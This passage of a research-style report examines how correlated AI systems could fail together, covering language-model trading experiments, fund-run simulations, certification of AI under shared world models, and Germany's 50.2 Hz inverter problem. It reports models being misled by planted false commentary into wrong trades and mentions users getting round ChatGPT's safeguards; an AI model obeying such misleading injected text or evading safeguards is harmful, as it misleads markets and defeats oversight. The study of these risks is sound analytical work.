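Here θ is the signal's natural rate of decay and δ is the extra decay that AI trading causes. With θ at 0.012 a month and no AI, the signal's half-life is about 58 months. It falls to 18 months if 70% of institutions use AI and the correlation between their signals is 0.6. The calculation assumes that AI systems are similar, so its result cannot be evidence that they are.

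### How similarly language models judge a share

Studies outside finance provide direct evidence that language models make similar mistakes. Ross and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models by Kim and co-authors, which found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. With three wrong options, random picks among them would match only a third of the time. Ross and colleagues also cite a study which found that such agreement is higher among more capable models.

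To test whether this carries over to trading, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios. The scenarios differed in a share's recent price movements, its volatility, analysts' opinions of it, and the gap between its price and its estimated value. Each model responded to every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers.

Models should all buy a share when it is clearly cheap, so agreement of this kind is no cause for concern. The researchers therefore removed the part of each model's trades that the price gap explained. Suppose one model usually buys 10 shares when the gap is $20, but buys only 6 when analysts are gloomy, which gives a leftover of −4. If another model usually buys 15 at that gap but buys 10 in the same scenario, its leftover is −5. The researchers calculated the correlation between the leftovers of each pair of models across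 the scenarios.

Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated residuals, whether capability was measured by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by a ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots' answers. A pair's average capability and whether the same company had made both models together explained 48 to 58% of the variation in this correlation across pairs.

Correlation limits how much traders' errors cancel out, just as it limited the benefit of spreading LTCM's money across 13 positions. By the same formula, if traders' leftovers have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of their average never falls below ρσ², however many traders join. Ross and colleagues estimate this minimum at 0.010, nearly half of a single model's variance of 0.021. Among the 10,000 coin-tossing traders in the earlier example, the typical gap between buying and selling was 10,000 shares.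 If their choices were this correlated, the gap would be about 690,000 shares.

Some of the correlation in the residuals could come from good judgment rather than mistakes, because a sensible trader may also respond to analysts or volatility. The correlation might also increase with capability partly because more capable models answer more consistently, since a model that answers almost at random cannot agree closely with anything.

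The sample is also small, with only seven models. They make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent and the statistical tests probably overstate how certain the result is. Most of the models were small or cheap, and none was its developer's most capable model when the study came out.

Ross and colleagues found no reliable sign that models from the same provider were more alike, and concluded that using more providers would not address the main source of correlation. But they tested at most two models from each of four providers, so only about three of the 21 pairs of models shared a provider, which is too few to show that the choice of provider does not matter.

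### True and false information

Ross and colleagues then put language models in a simulated market for one share. The share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and dropped to 90 after two-thirds. Each run combined copies of one language model with traders who bought and sold at random. The price moved in proportion to the difference between buying and selling.

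The price stayed closer to the share's true value as the proportion of traders that were language models increased. When they made up the whole market, the average error ranged from about 1.3 points for a small Gemini model to 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Gemini model did best because it placed the largest orders when it detected a gap between price and value. The models' agreement steadied the market because they bought when the price was below the share's value.

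However, the models had a considerable advantage because each was given an estimate of the true value. Real investors have to work out for themselves what a company is worth, and they may all make the same mistake.

In a second version, the researchers added eight pieces of commentary to every model's instructions in each round. The commentary claimed that the estimate was 25–30% too high and told the models to trade on a lower one. Suppose the true value rises to 120 while the price is still 100. A model that treats the estimate as 25% too high values the share at 96, so it sells when it should buy.

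When language models made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Without false commentary, every order the models placed pushed the price in the right direction. When they all received the same false commentary, the share of orders that did so fell to 68% for the Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Sonnet. The models' mistakes added up because they shared the same false information, whereas random traders' mistakes tend to cancel out.

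This part of the study measures obedience to some extent, since people whose employer told them to use a lower estimate would probably have traded the same way. Real investors also rarely all receive the same false report time after time. The simulation left out borrowing and forced sales, which did much of the damage in the financial crises. It therefore shows how shared information can mislead many traders at once, but not how their sales could set off more sales.

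The results on capability are also mixed. Sonnet was the most capable of the three models and was misled most often, but three models are too few to show a trend. When the information was accurate, the share price tracked its true value less closely with Sonnet than with the other two because Sonnet traded more cautiously.

### When copies of the same model disagree

Using the same model does not guarantee the same decision. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), published by the European Central Bank, compares language models with Q-learning agents, which are simple programs that learn by trial and error. Both decided whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund.

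The full paper (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, *Ex Machina*) describes a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom can withdraw early and receive 1. To pay them, the fund has to sell assets at a loss, which leaves less for everyone else. If *W* investors withdraw, each one who stays receives

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ measures the strength of the economy. At θ = 0.6, an investor who stays receives 1.2 if nobody withdraws, but only about 0.79 if the other 29 do. It is therefore best to stay if the others stay and to leave if they leave. Below θ = 0.5, everyone should withdraw whatever the others do, and above about 0.77, everyone should stay.

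Between these limits, the Q-learning agents all withdrew when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. The language model investors were 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1 model with identical instructions, but some stayed and others left, depending on what each expected the rest to do.

The researchers then introduced default risk, so an investor who stayed might receive nothing, although the average payment did not change. The language models behaved almost exactly as before, but the Q-learning agents usually all withdrew, even when the economy was strong and staying would have paid better on average.

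Their learning rule explains why. After each round, an agent updates its estimate of what an action is worth:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payment

Suppose staying pays 2 four times out of five and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.6. Five defaults in a row cut the agent's estimate from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain payment of 1 for leaving. The agent then stays only when it experiments, which it does less as training goes on, so it may never correct the mistake. Each agent learned separately, but the same method led them all to the same bad decision.

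The language models sometimes agreed. When each received its own slightly inaccurate signal about the economy, they all reasoned that each would withdraw if its own signal fell below some threshold. At θ = 0.55, 14 stayed and 16 withdrew because their signals differed. This helps reconcile the results with those of Ross and colleagues. Copies of a model seem most likely to agree when their information supports one clear answer, and may disagree when several answers are equally reasonable. In a real crisis, a widely read news report might be enough to make them agree.

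Hansen and Lee, economists in the Federal Reserve System, tested whether language models copy other traders. They took an experiment in which 32 finance professionals had received private hints about an asset's value and could see earlier trades, and repeated it with four language models. The professionals made the choice their hints supported 46–51% of the time. The models did so 61–97% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment. The professionals ignored their hints and traded on others' actions in about 20% of decisions, compared with 0–9% for the models.

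This suggests that language models could make bubbles less common, but it does not address the main danger of many traders using the same model. Traders who never copy each other can still sell at the same time if they all use the same model to interpret the same news. Hansen and Lee recognize this and leave the effects of shared models to other research.

In their experiment, the models did well when green meant that an asset was probably valuable and red meant that it probably was not. When the researchers reversed the colors, the models rarely made the choice that their information supported. Many traders using such a model could make the same mistake without knowing what the others were doing.

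### Which similarities cause a sell-off

Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated a market in which AI agents manage portfolios of 20 large US shares for individual clients. Each agent forms a view of the shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. Half the agents have a volatility target, which forces sales much as a VaR limit does. Separately, 30% of agents halve their risky holdings once a client has lost 15%. The simulation combines real share returns from 1990 to 2022 with the price impact of the agents' trades, which follows the square-root law and fades over time.

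Kohli mainly measures severe five-day falls caused by the agents' own trades, using the size of fall exceeded in only 1% of five-day periods. This fall was about 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% at 5% and 2.2% at 15%. It was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large for agents that constantly checked risk and traded immediately as for a traditional automated adviser with the same views that reviewed each client once a month.

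He then tested changes that might prevent the agents from selling together:

| Change | Effect on a severe five-day fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant one | No measurable change |
| Much more personalized views | 6% larger |
| A large amount of random noise in each agent's views | 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| A cap on the agents' combined daily trading under stress | 35% smaller |
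| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | 52% smaller |
| The last three changes together | 63% smaller |

Making the agents' opinions more varied did not help, because an agent that prefers one share to another usually sells the second to buy the first. This can move individual share prices a lot but takes little money out of the market as a whole. The risk rules, by contrast, make many agents cut back on every share at the same time. Different settings worked best against volatility targets, while slower trading worked best against the rule that halves holdings after a loss.

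The number of providers still matters if one of them fails. Share prices fell by up to 1.05% when false bad news reached only the dominant provider, which about 80% of the agents used, and by 0.19% when it reached only one of ten equal providers. When the false news reached every provider, share prices fell by about 1.2% regardless of the number of providers.

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with the three successful changes. In the 2008 replay, they made the final low slightly shallower because they sold early and bought back before prices reached the bottom.

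The finding about providers depends partly on how Kohli built the simulation. His agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. Their risk rules do not depend on which provider they use, so switching providers cannot make those rules more varied. If real language models decided when to cut risk, having more providers might help more. The size of the falls also depends on the square-root law of price impact. With linear impact and risk rules for every agent, the severe fall grew from 3.1% to 10.5% as the agents' share of the market rose from 5% to 20%.

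Kohli suggests that regulators monitor AI agents' combined trades instead of counting the agents' providers. In his simulations, an index based on those trades, market volatility and price impact explained 56% of the variation in later severe falls, while the concentration of providers explained essentially none. Trading platforms could protect clients' privacy by reporting only totals, but regulators do not yet have those totals. Clients' portfolios and agents' risk settings are private, and nobody knows precisely how much money AI agents manage.

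## What the precedent shows for AI systems certified under one world model

Kohli's proposal would let regulators watch what AI agents do together once they are trading. Other researchers want proof that an AI system is safe before anyone deploys it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests cannot give the confidence that society expects of aircraft and nuclear plants, because testers can miss a serious fault. It notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper proposes a mathematical guarantee instead. Like portfolio insurance, such a guarantee depends on assumptions about the world that wide use could make false.

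### A proof inside a model

The guarantee needs three components:

1. A world model, which is a formal description of the AI system's environment. For each state of the world and each action by the system, it gives the probabilities of what happens next, or a range of probabilities where nobody knows the odds.
2. A safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable.
3. A verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

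A hypothetical AI system charges an electric car at 7 kilowatts (kW) in the cheapest hour of the night. The cable under the street can carry 100 kW, and the specification requires that the load never exceed that limit. In the world model, everything else on the street uses at most 80 kW. The verifier therefore calculates a maximum load of 87 kW and certifies the system.

If one neighbor buys the same system, the load can reach 94 kW, which is still safe. If two neighbors buy it, all three cars charge in the same cheap hour and the load can reach 101 kW. The proof contains no error, but its world model did not include other chargers.

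Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. This should prevent wide use of certified systems from undermining the model's assumptions. But their formal version ties each guarantee to one world model and one policy (the rule by which a system chooses its actions), and it accounts for other copies of the system only if someone includes them in the environment. Certifying a thousand systems separately therefore does not guarantee that they will meet the specification when they operate together.

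Dalrymple and colleagues describe a related problem with self-driving cars. A car might complete a million test miles safely, but the result could stop being valid if human drivers got used to such cars and became more aggressive around them. Dalrymple and colleagues also say developers should assume that powerful AI will create situations nobody has seen before.

David Dalrymple went on to lead a program called Safeguarded AI at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to ARIA, the original plan was to combine scientific world models and proofs into a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would reduce the risks of other AI agents. In November 2025, ARIA announced that it was changing the program's direction because AI capabilities had improved faster than expected (ARIA, 2025). According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the program moved away from its planned machine-learning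 work, expanded its work on mathematical tools and shifted its applications toward cybersecurity. The revised plan is for fleets of AI agents to produce software and other products that come with proofs.

Software is easier to certify than a power grid because its proof can often rely on a much simpler world model. But everyone who runs the same verified program still shares any mistake in its specification.

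### Proving the parts separately

A certifier could try to prove that a whole street of chargers is safe, but the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of systems. Engineers often instead prove each part safe given assumptions about the rest, a method called assume-guarantee reasoning. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) defines a part as guaranteeing a property under an assumption if every system that contains the part and satisfies the assumption also has the property.

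Suppose two chargers can each draw up to 15 kW from a cable with 20 kW to spare. One charger is safe if the other never draws more than 5 kW. If an engineer can prove that the other charger will stay within this limit whatever happens around it, the two proofs together show that the cable is safe.

The reasoning can fail when the assumptions are circular. Suppose each certificate guarantees that its charger will stay below 10 kW as long as the other one does. If both jump to 15 kW at the same moment, the cable is overloaded by 10 kW, but both certificates are still true because each guarantee depended on the other charger staying below 10 kW.

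Ordering the promises in time solves this. Each charger promises to stay below 10 kW in any second if the other did so in every earlier second. If both start below 10 kW, neither can be the first to exceed it. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) uses this kind of argument, in which no component needs to assume anything about what the others will do next. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) gives a circular rule for systems that behave partly at random, and restricts the events that each assumption can refer to.

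Ordering the promises stops the chargers from setting each other off, but an outside event can still affect both. If each promise also depends on the street's heaters staying within their usual limit, one very cold night that pushes them past it cancels both promises in the same second. Bad news had a similar effect on portfolio insurers in 1987.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) argues that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe in a group. It also proves that no algorithm can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever run a dangerous program. With limits on memory and running time, the problem becomes solvable, but solving it can still take impractically long.

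This weakens the case for guaranteed safety less than the paper's title suggests. A verifier can refuse to certify any system it cannot prove safe, and designers can build systems that are easier to check. The problem with groups of systems is harder to avoid because a system's designer does not choose which others will run alongside it.

### Retraining on a world the model has changed

A certifier could update the world model as systems spread, but the new data would partly reflect the behavior of systems it had already certified. Research on performative prediction covers this problem of forecasts that alter what they forecast. A model is at a stable point if it best fits the data its own use produces, so retraining would not change it.

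Suppose an app predicts how many minutes a road will take, and more drivers choose the road when the prediction is low. If *a* is the share of drivers who use the app, then

actual time = 30 + 1.5 × a × (30 − predicted time)

A prediction of 30 minutes is a stable point, because it comes true. Suppose the app starts at 20 minutes and then predicts each day what it measured the day before:

| Day | Prediction if a third of drivers use the app | Prediction if all drivers use it |
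|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 35 | 45 |
| 3 | 27.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 31.3 | 63.8 |

When a third of drivers use the app, its predictions settle at 30 minutes, but when all of them use it, the same method produces errors that grow each day. Retraining stops converging when 1.5 × *a*, which works much like the feedback factor *g*, reaches 1. This happens when two-thirds of drivers use the app.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the general condition. Retraining is sure to reach a single stable point if

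ε < γ / β

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. The other two numbers describe the penalty for errors: γ is how sharply the penalty curves, and β limits how fast its slope can change. For the app, with squared errors as the penalty, γ / β is 1 and ε is 1.5 × *a*.

A stable model can still perform poorly. *Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that under certain conditions stable models perform almost as well as the best possible model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which the only stable model is the worst one available. Some of these examples meet the condition for convergence, so repeated retraining would lead to that model.

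A stable world model for the street would correctly predict that chargers in three homes would overload the cable, so the verifier should refuse a third certificate. The certifier therefore has to find a number of copies at which the world model is accurate and the specification holds. If the first sign of trouble is a burned-out cable, waiting for new data is a poor way to find that number.

### Independent failures and one shared error

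Suppose 1,000 certified systems each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year. They might fail independently, or they might all fail together because of one error in the world model they share:

| In one year | Independent failures | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| Chance of two or more | 0.47% | 0.01% |
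| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 40 quadrillion | 0.01% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Practically zero | 0.01% |

Independent failures and a shared error would be equally bad on average if each failure did the same amount of harm. But if repair crews could handle only ten failures at a time, independent failures would almost never overwhelm them, whereas a shared error would leave 990 systems without help.

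Even a small shared part of the risk matters. If 1% of each system's risk came from the shared error, the chance of all 1,000 failing together would be one in a million a year, which is tens of billions of times the chance of ten independent failures.

Testing one system cannot show whether failures across systems are independent or come from a shared error, because that system's own chance of failure is the same in both cases. The chance of ten years without a failure is 37% if failures are independent and 99.9% if they come from a shared error. A long period without failures is therefore weak evidence of a shared error, which is the more dangerous case.

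Backup systems have the same weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is only 1 in 100 million. If the same modeling error affects both, the chance is still 1 in 10,000. Since AI models often make the same mistakes, a certifier should not assume that two of them give independent protection.

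The world model may also be wrong more often than the proof suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple adjustment. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of *n* steps, a system with a perfect proof is safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps for a year and an ε of one in a million, this is 99.1%. The remaining 0.9% is far larger than 1 in 10,000, and if 1,000 systems use the same world model, it is largely a risk that all their guarantees fail together. (A wrong world model doesn't always lead to harm, so 0.9% is an upper limit.)

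### The solar inverters that switched off together

German electrical engineers faced a real case of this kind. Europe's power grid runs at about 50 hertz (Hz), or cycles a second. This frequency rises when generators supply more power than customers use and falls when they supply less. Any device connected to the grid can measure it.

Germany's old rule required generators on the low-voltage network, including rooftop solar panels, to disconnect when the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz, according to FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011). FNN is the grid technology forum of VDE, a German engineering association. The inverter, which converts a panel's current into a form the grid can use, switched the panel off automatically. While solar panels were rare, this was harmless and even helped a little, because disconnecting a few generators reduces a surplus of power.

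By 2011, solar panels were common. The four German grid operators, the solar industry's association and FNN commissioned a study from the consulting firm Ecofys and the University of Stuttgart. *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page by Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), reports the study's main finding that about 9 gigawatts (GW) of solar power could shut down at once on a sunny day, as much as 9 to 13 large power plants produce. The European grid's reserve could replace at most 3 GW, so the ministry could not rule out a power failure.

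A simplified example shows how the danger grew. Suppose a surplus of 2 GW pushes the frequency to 50.2 Hz:

| Solar power that disconnects | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 GW | The surplus falls to 1 GW |
| 2 GW | Supply matches demand |
| 5 GW | A shortage of 3 GW, which the reserve can just cover |
| 9 GW | A shortage of 7 GW, more than twice the reserve |

Every inverter in the last row follows the rule perfectly. The case meets all four conditions under which a rule's popularity undermines it, though it involves no traders or prices. It differs from the financial crises in that engineers found the danger by calculation rather than after a disaster.

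From April 2011, new installations followed a different rule, but the old ones needed new settings. VDE expected this to take three to four years, at a rate of 8,500 to 11,000 installations a month. The government made the change compulsory with the *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (2012), an ordinance on grid stability. pv magazine (2014) reported that 200,000 installations had been refitted by August 2014, but that the work on about 90,000 mid-sized ones had missed its May deadline. Grid operators, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part, which caused delays. Italy and other countries planned refits too, according to NS Energy.

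Modern inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises and switch off at different frequencies. Clean Energy Wire reports that this has been mandatory across Europe since 2018 and has already helped stabilize the grid on some occasions. Varying the settings also worked best in Kohli's simulation of AI traders. *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, by DNV, a company that tests and certifies equipment, recommends testing the whole system as well as its components.

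### Testing the comparison with finance

The argument that certified AI systems could repeat the financial pattern has four premises:

1. Certifiers check many AI systems against the same world model.
2. The systems respond to the same signals in similar ways.
3. Their environment can absorb only a limited amount of joint action.
4. The world model leaves out how many systems there are or how they act together.

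If all four are true, many certificates can become false at once, although every proof is correct.

A shared world model seems likely if this kind of certification becomes common. Dalrymple and colleagues expect most of the cost to come from developing specifications and verification methods, after which checking each new system would be cheap, so companies would have good reason to reuse existing work. Portfolio insurers shared a trading rule, whereas AI systems certified under one world model would share a test. Two systems with different policies could pass that test and act differently, although they would have the same blind spots. Copies of a single system would also share a policy.

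How the systems are used determines whether they respond to the same signals. Inverters across Europe measure nearly the same grid frequency, while copies of a medical AI system each process data from a different patient. Even identical language models sometimes give different answers, as they did when asked whether to withdraw money from a simulated fund.

AI systems used in power grids, roads and markets share limited capacity, but many other AI systems do not. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certifying AI systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA, and those systems would not compete for anything. A shared error could still be disastrous without any overload, because someone who found a dangerous sequence that the screening missed could order it from any company with the same system.

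Of the comparison's premises, the easiest to prevent is that the world model leaves out the number of systems certified under it, because the definition of guaranteed safety already rules out such a model. The comparison therefore points to a mistake that certifiers could make, but does not refute the approach. The mistake is easy to make, since financial risk models and the German rule for inverters both left out the number of their users.

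Markets differ from most settings for AI in three relevant ways. First, a price transmits the effect of every sale to all other traders, so one forced sale can cause another. Systems without such a link may overload something together, but one system's action will not trigger another's. The power grid is a partial exception, because its frequency transmits the effect of each disconnection to every inverter.

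Traders compete with each other, as when some sold ahead of portfolio insurers in 1987. Copies of an AI system that serve one owner have no such reason to compete, though copies that serve rival companies might.

A certifier could limit the number of copies of an AI system or include those copies in the world model. Nobody had that power over portfolio insurance, and this is the best reason to expect certified AI to do better than finance did. But the certifier has to notice the problem first. Germany set its rule for inverters centrally, and the rule still remained in force until there were enough inverters to threaten the grid.

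Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use the 2010 flash crash as a precedent. They describe it as a feedback loop among trading algorithms that moved too fast for people to react, though they accept that high-frequency traders did not cause it. They warn that agents with similar strategies and signals may all sell at once, and that this could become much worse if a handful of AI models decided for a vast number of agents that only seem different.

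The flash crash is a good precedent for the dangers of speed and of many automated systems stopping at once, but a weak one for shared models, because there is no evidence that trading firms used the same software.

Hammond and colleagues also describe an experiment in which using different models made coordination worse. They trained one language model on US driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Although variety is useful when systems might overload something together, it is harmful when they need to follow the same convention.

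### What a certificate would have to state

The street shows what is missing from a certificate for a single system. The cable is safe if

N × q × x ≤ C

where *N* is the number of copies, *q* the largest share of them that can act at once, *x* the load from each one, and *C* the spare capacity. With 20 kW to spare and 7 kW per car, the limit is two copies if all of them can charge together. If the certifier can prove that at most a third ever charge at once, the limit is eight.

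A certificate would therefore have to state:

- **The number of copies assumed.** This has to include other companies' products that use the same capacity, since the cable carries their load too.
- **Their joint behavior.** The certificate needs the largest combined action that the copies could take in response to one signal, including under stress. Without good evidence that they act at different times, *q* should be 1.
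- **What voids it.** The guarantee should end if the number of copies exceeds the limit, an update changes how they act, the spare capacity shrinks, or measurements contradict the world model.

To handle human behavior, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a world model that allows a set of possible actions, with a proof that covers all of them. A certifier could treat other copies of an AI system the same way, without predicting exactly what each will do. For example, the model could let every other charger draw anything from 0 to 7 kW. If each charger has a fixed physical limit of 7 kW, the assumptions are not circular. However, such a cautious proof allows fewer copies.

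Where proof is impractical, certifiers could test systems together, much as the Bank of England tested financial firms. *Emergence World* (2026) warns that a model certified as safe on its own may behave unsafely among models from other companies, and recommends testing it in realistic mixtures of models. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) gives a method for finding which parts of an environment an agent can handle reliably. This could help define where a certificate applies, but it does not yet cover several agents at once.

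The limit on copies also needs enforcement. Hammond and colleagues suggest capping the number of interacting agents, charging for access as some cities charge drivers in busy areas, staggering updates, and pausing systems when their behavior crosses a threshold. A certifier could easily count registered copies but would have trouble counting copies that people run without permission.

Ending a guarantee can be dangerous too. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring each system and switching to a trustworthy backup if the world model proves wrong. If 1,000 systems share that world model, one unexpected event could switch them all to their backups at once, just as the inverters would all have switched off when the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz. The certificate should therefore cover what happens if every copy switches at the same moment, and if that would be unsafe, the copies need to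 switch in stages. Certificates with a fixed end date should also expire on different days.
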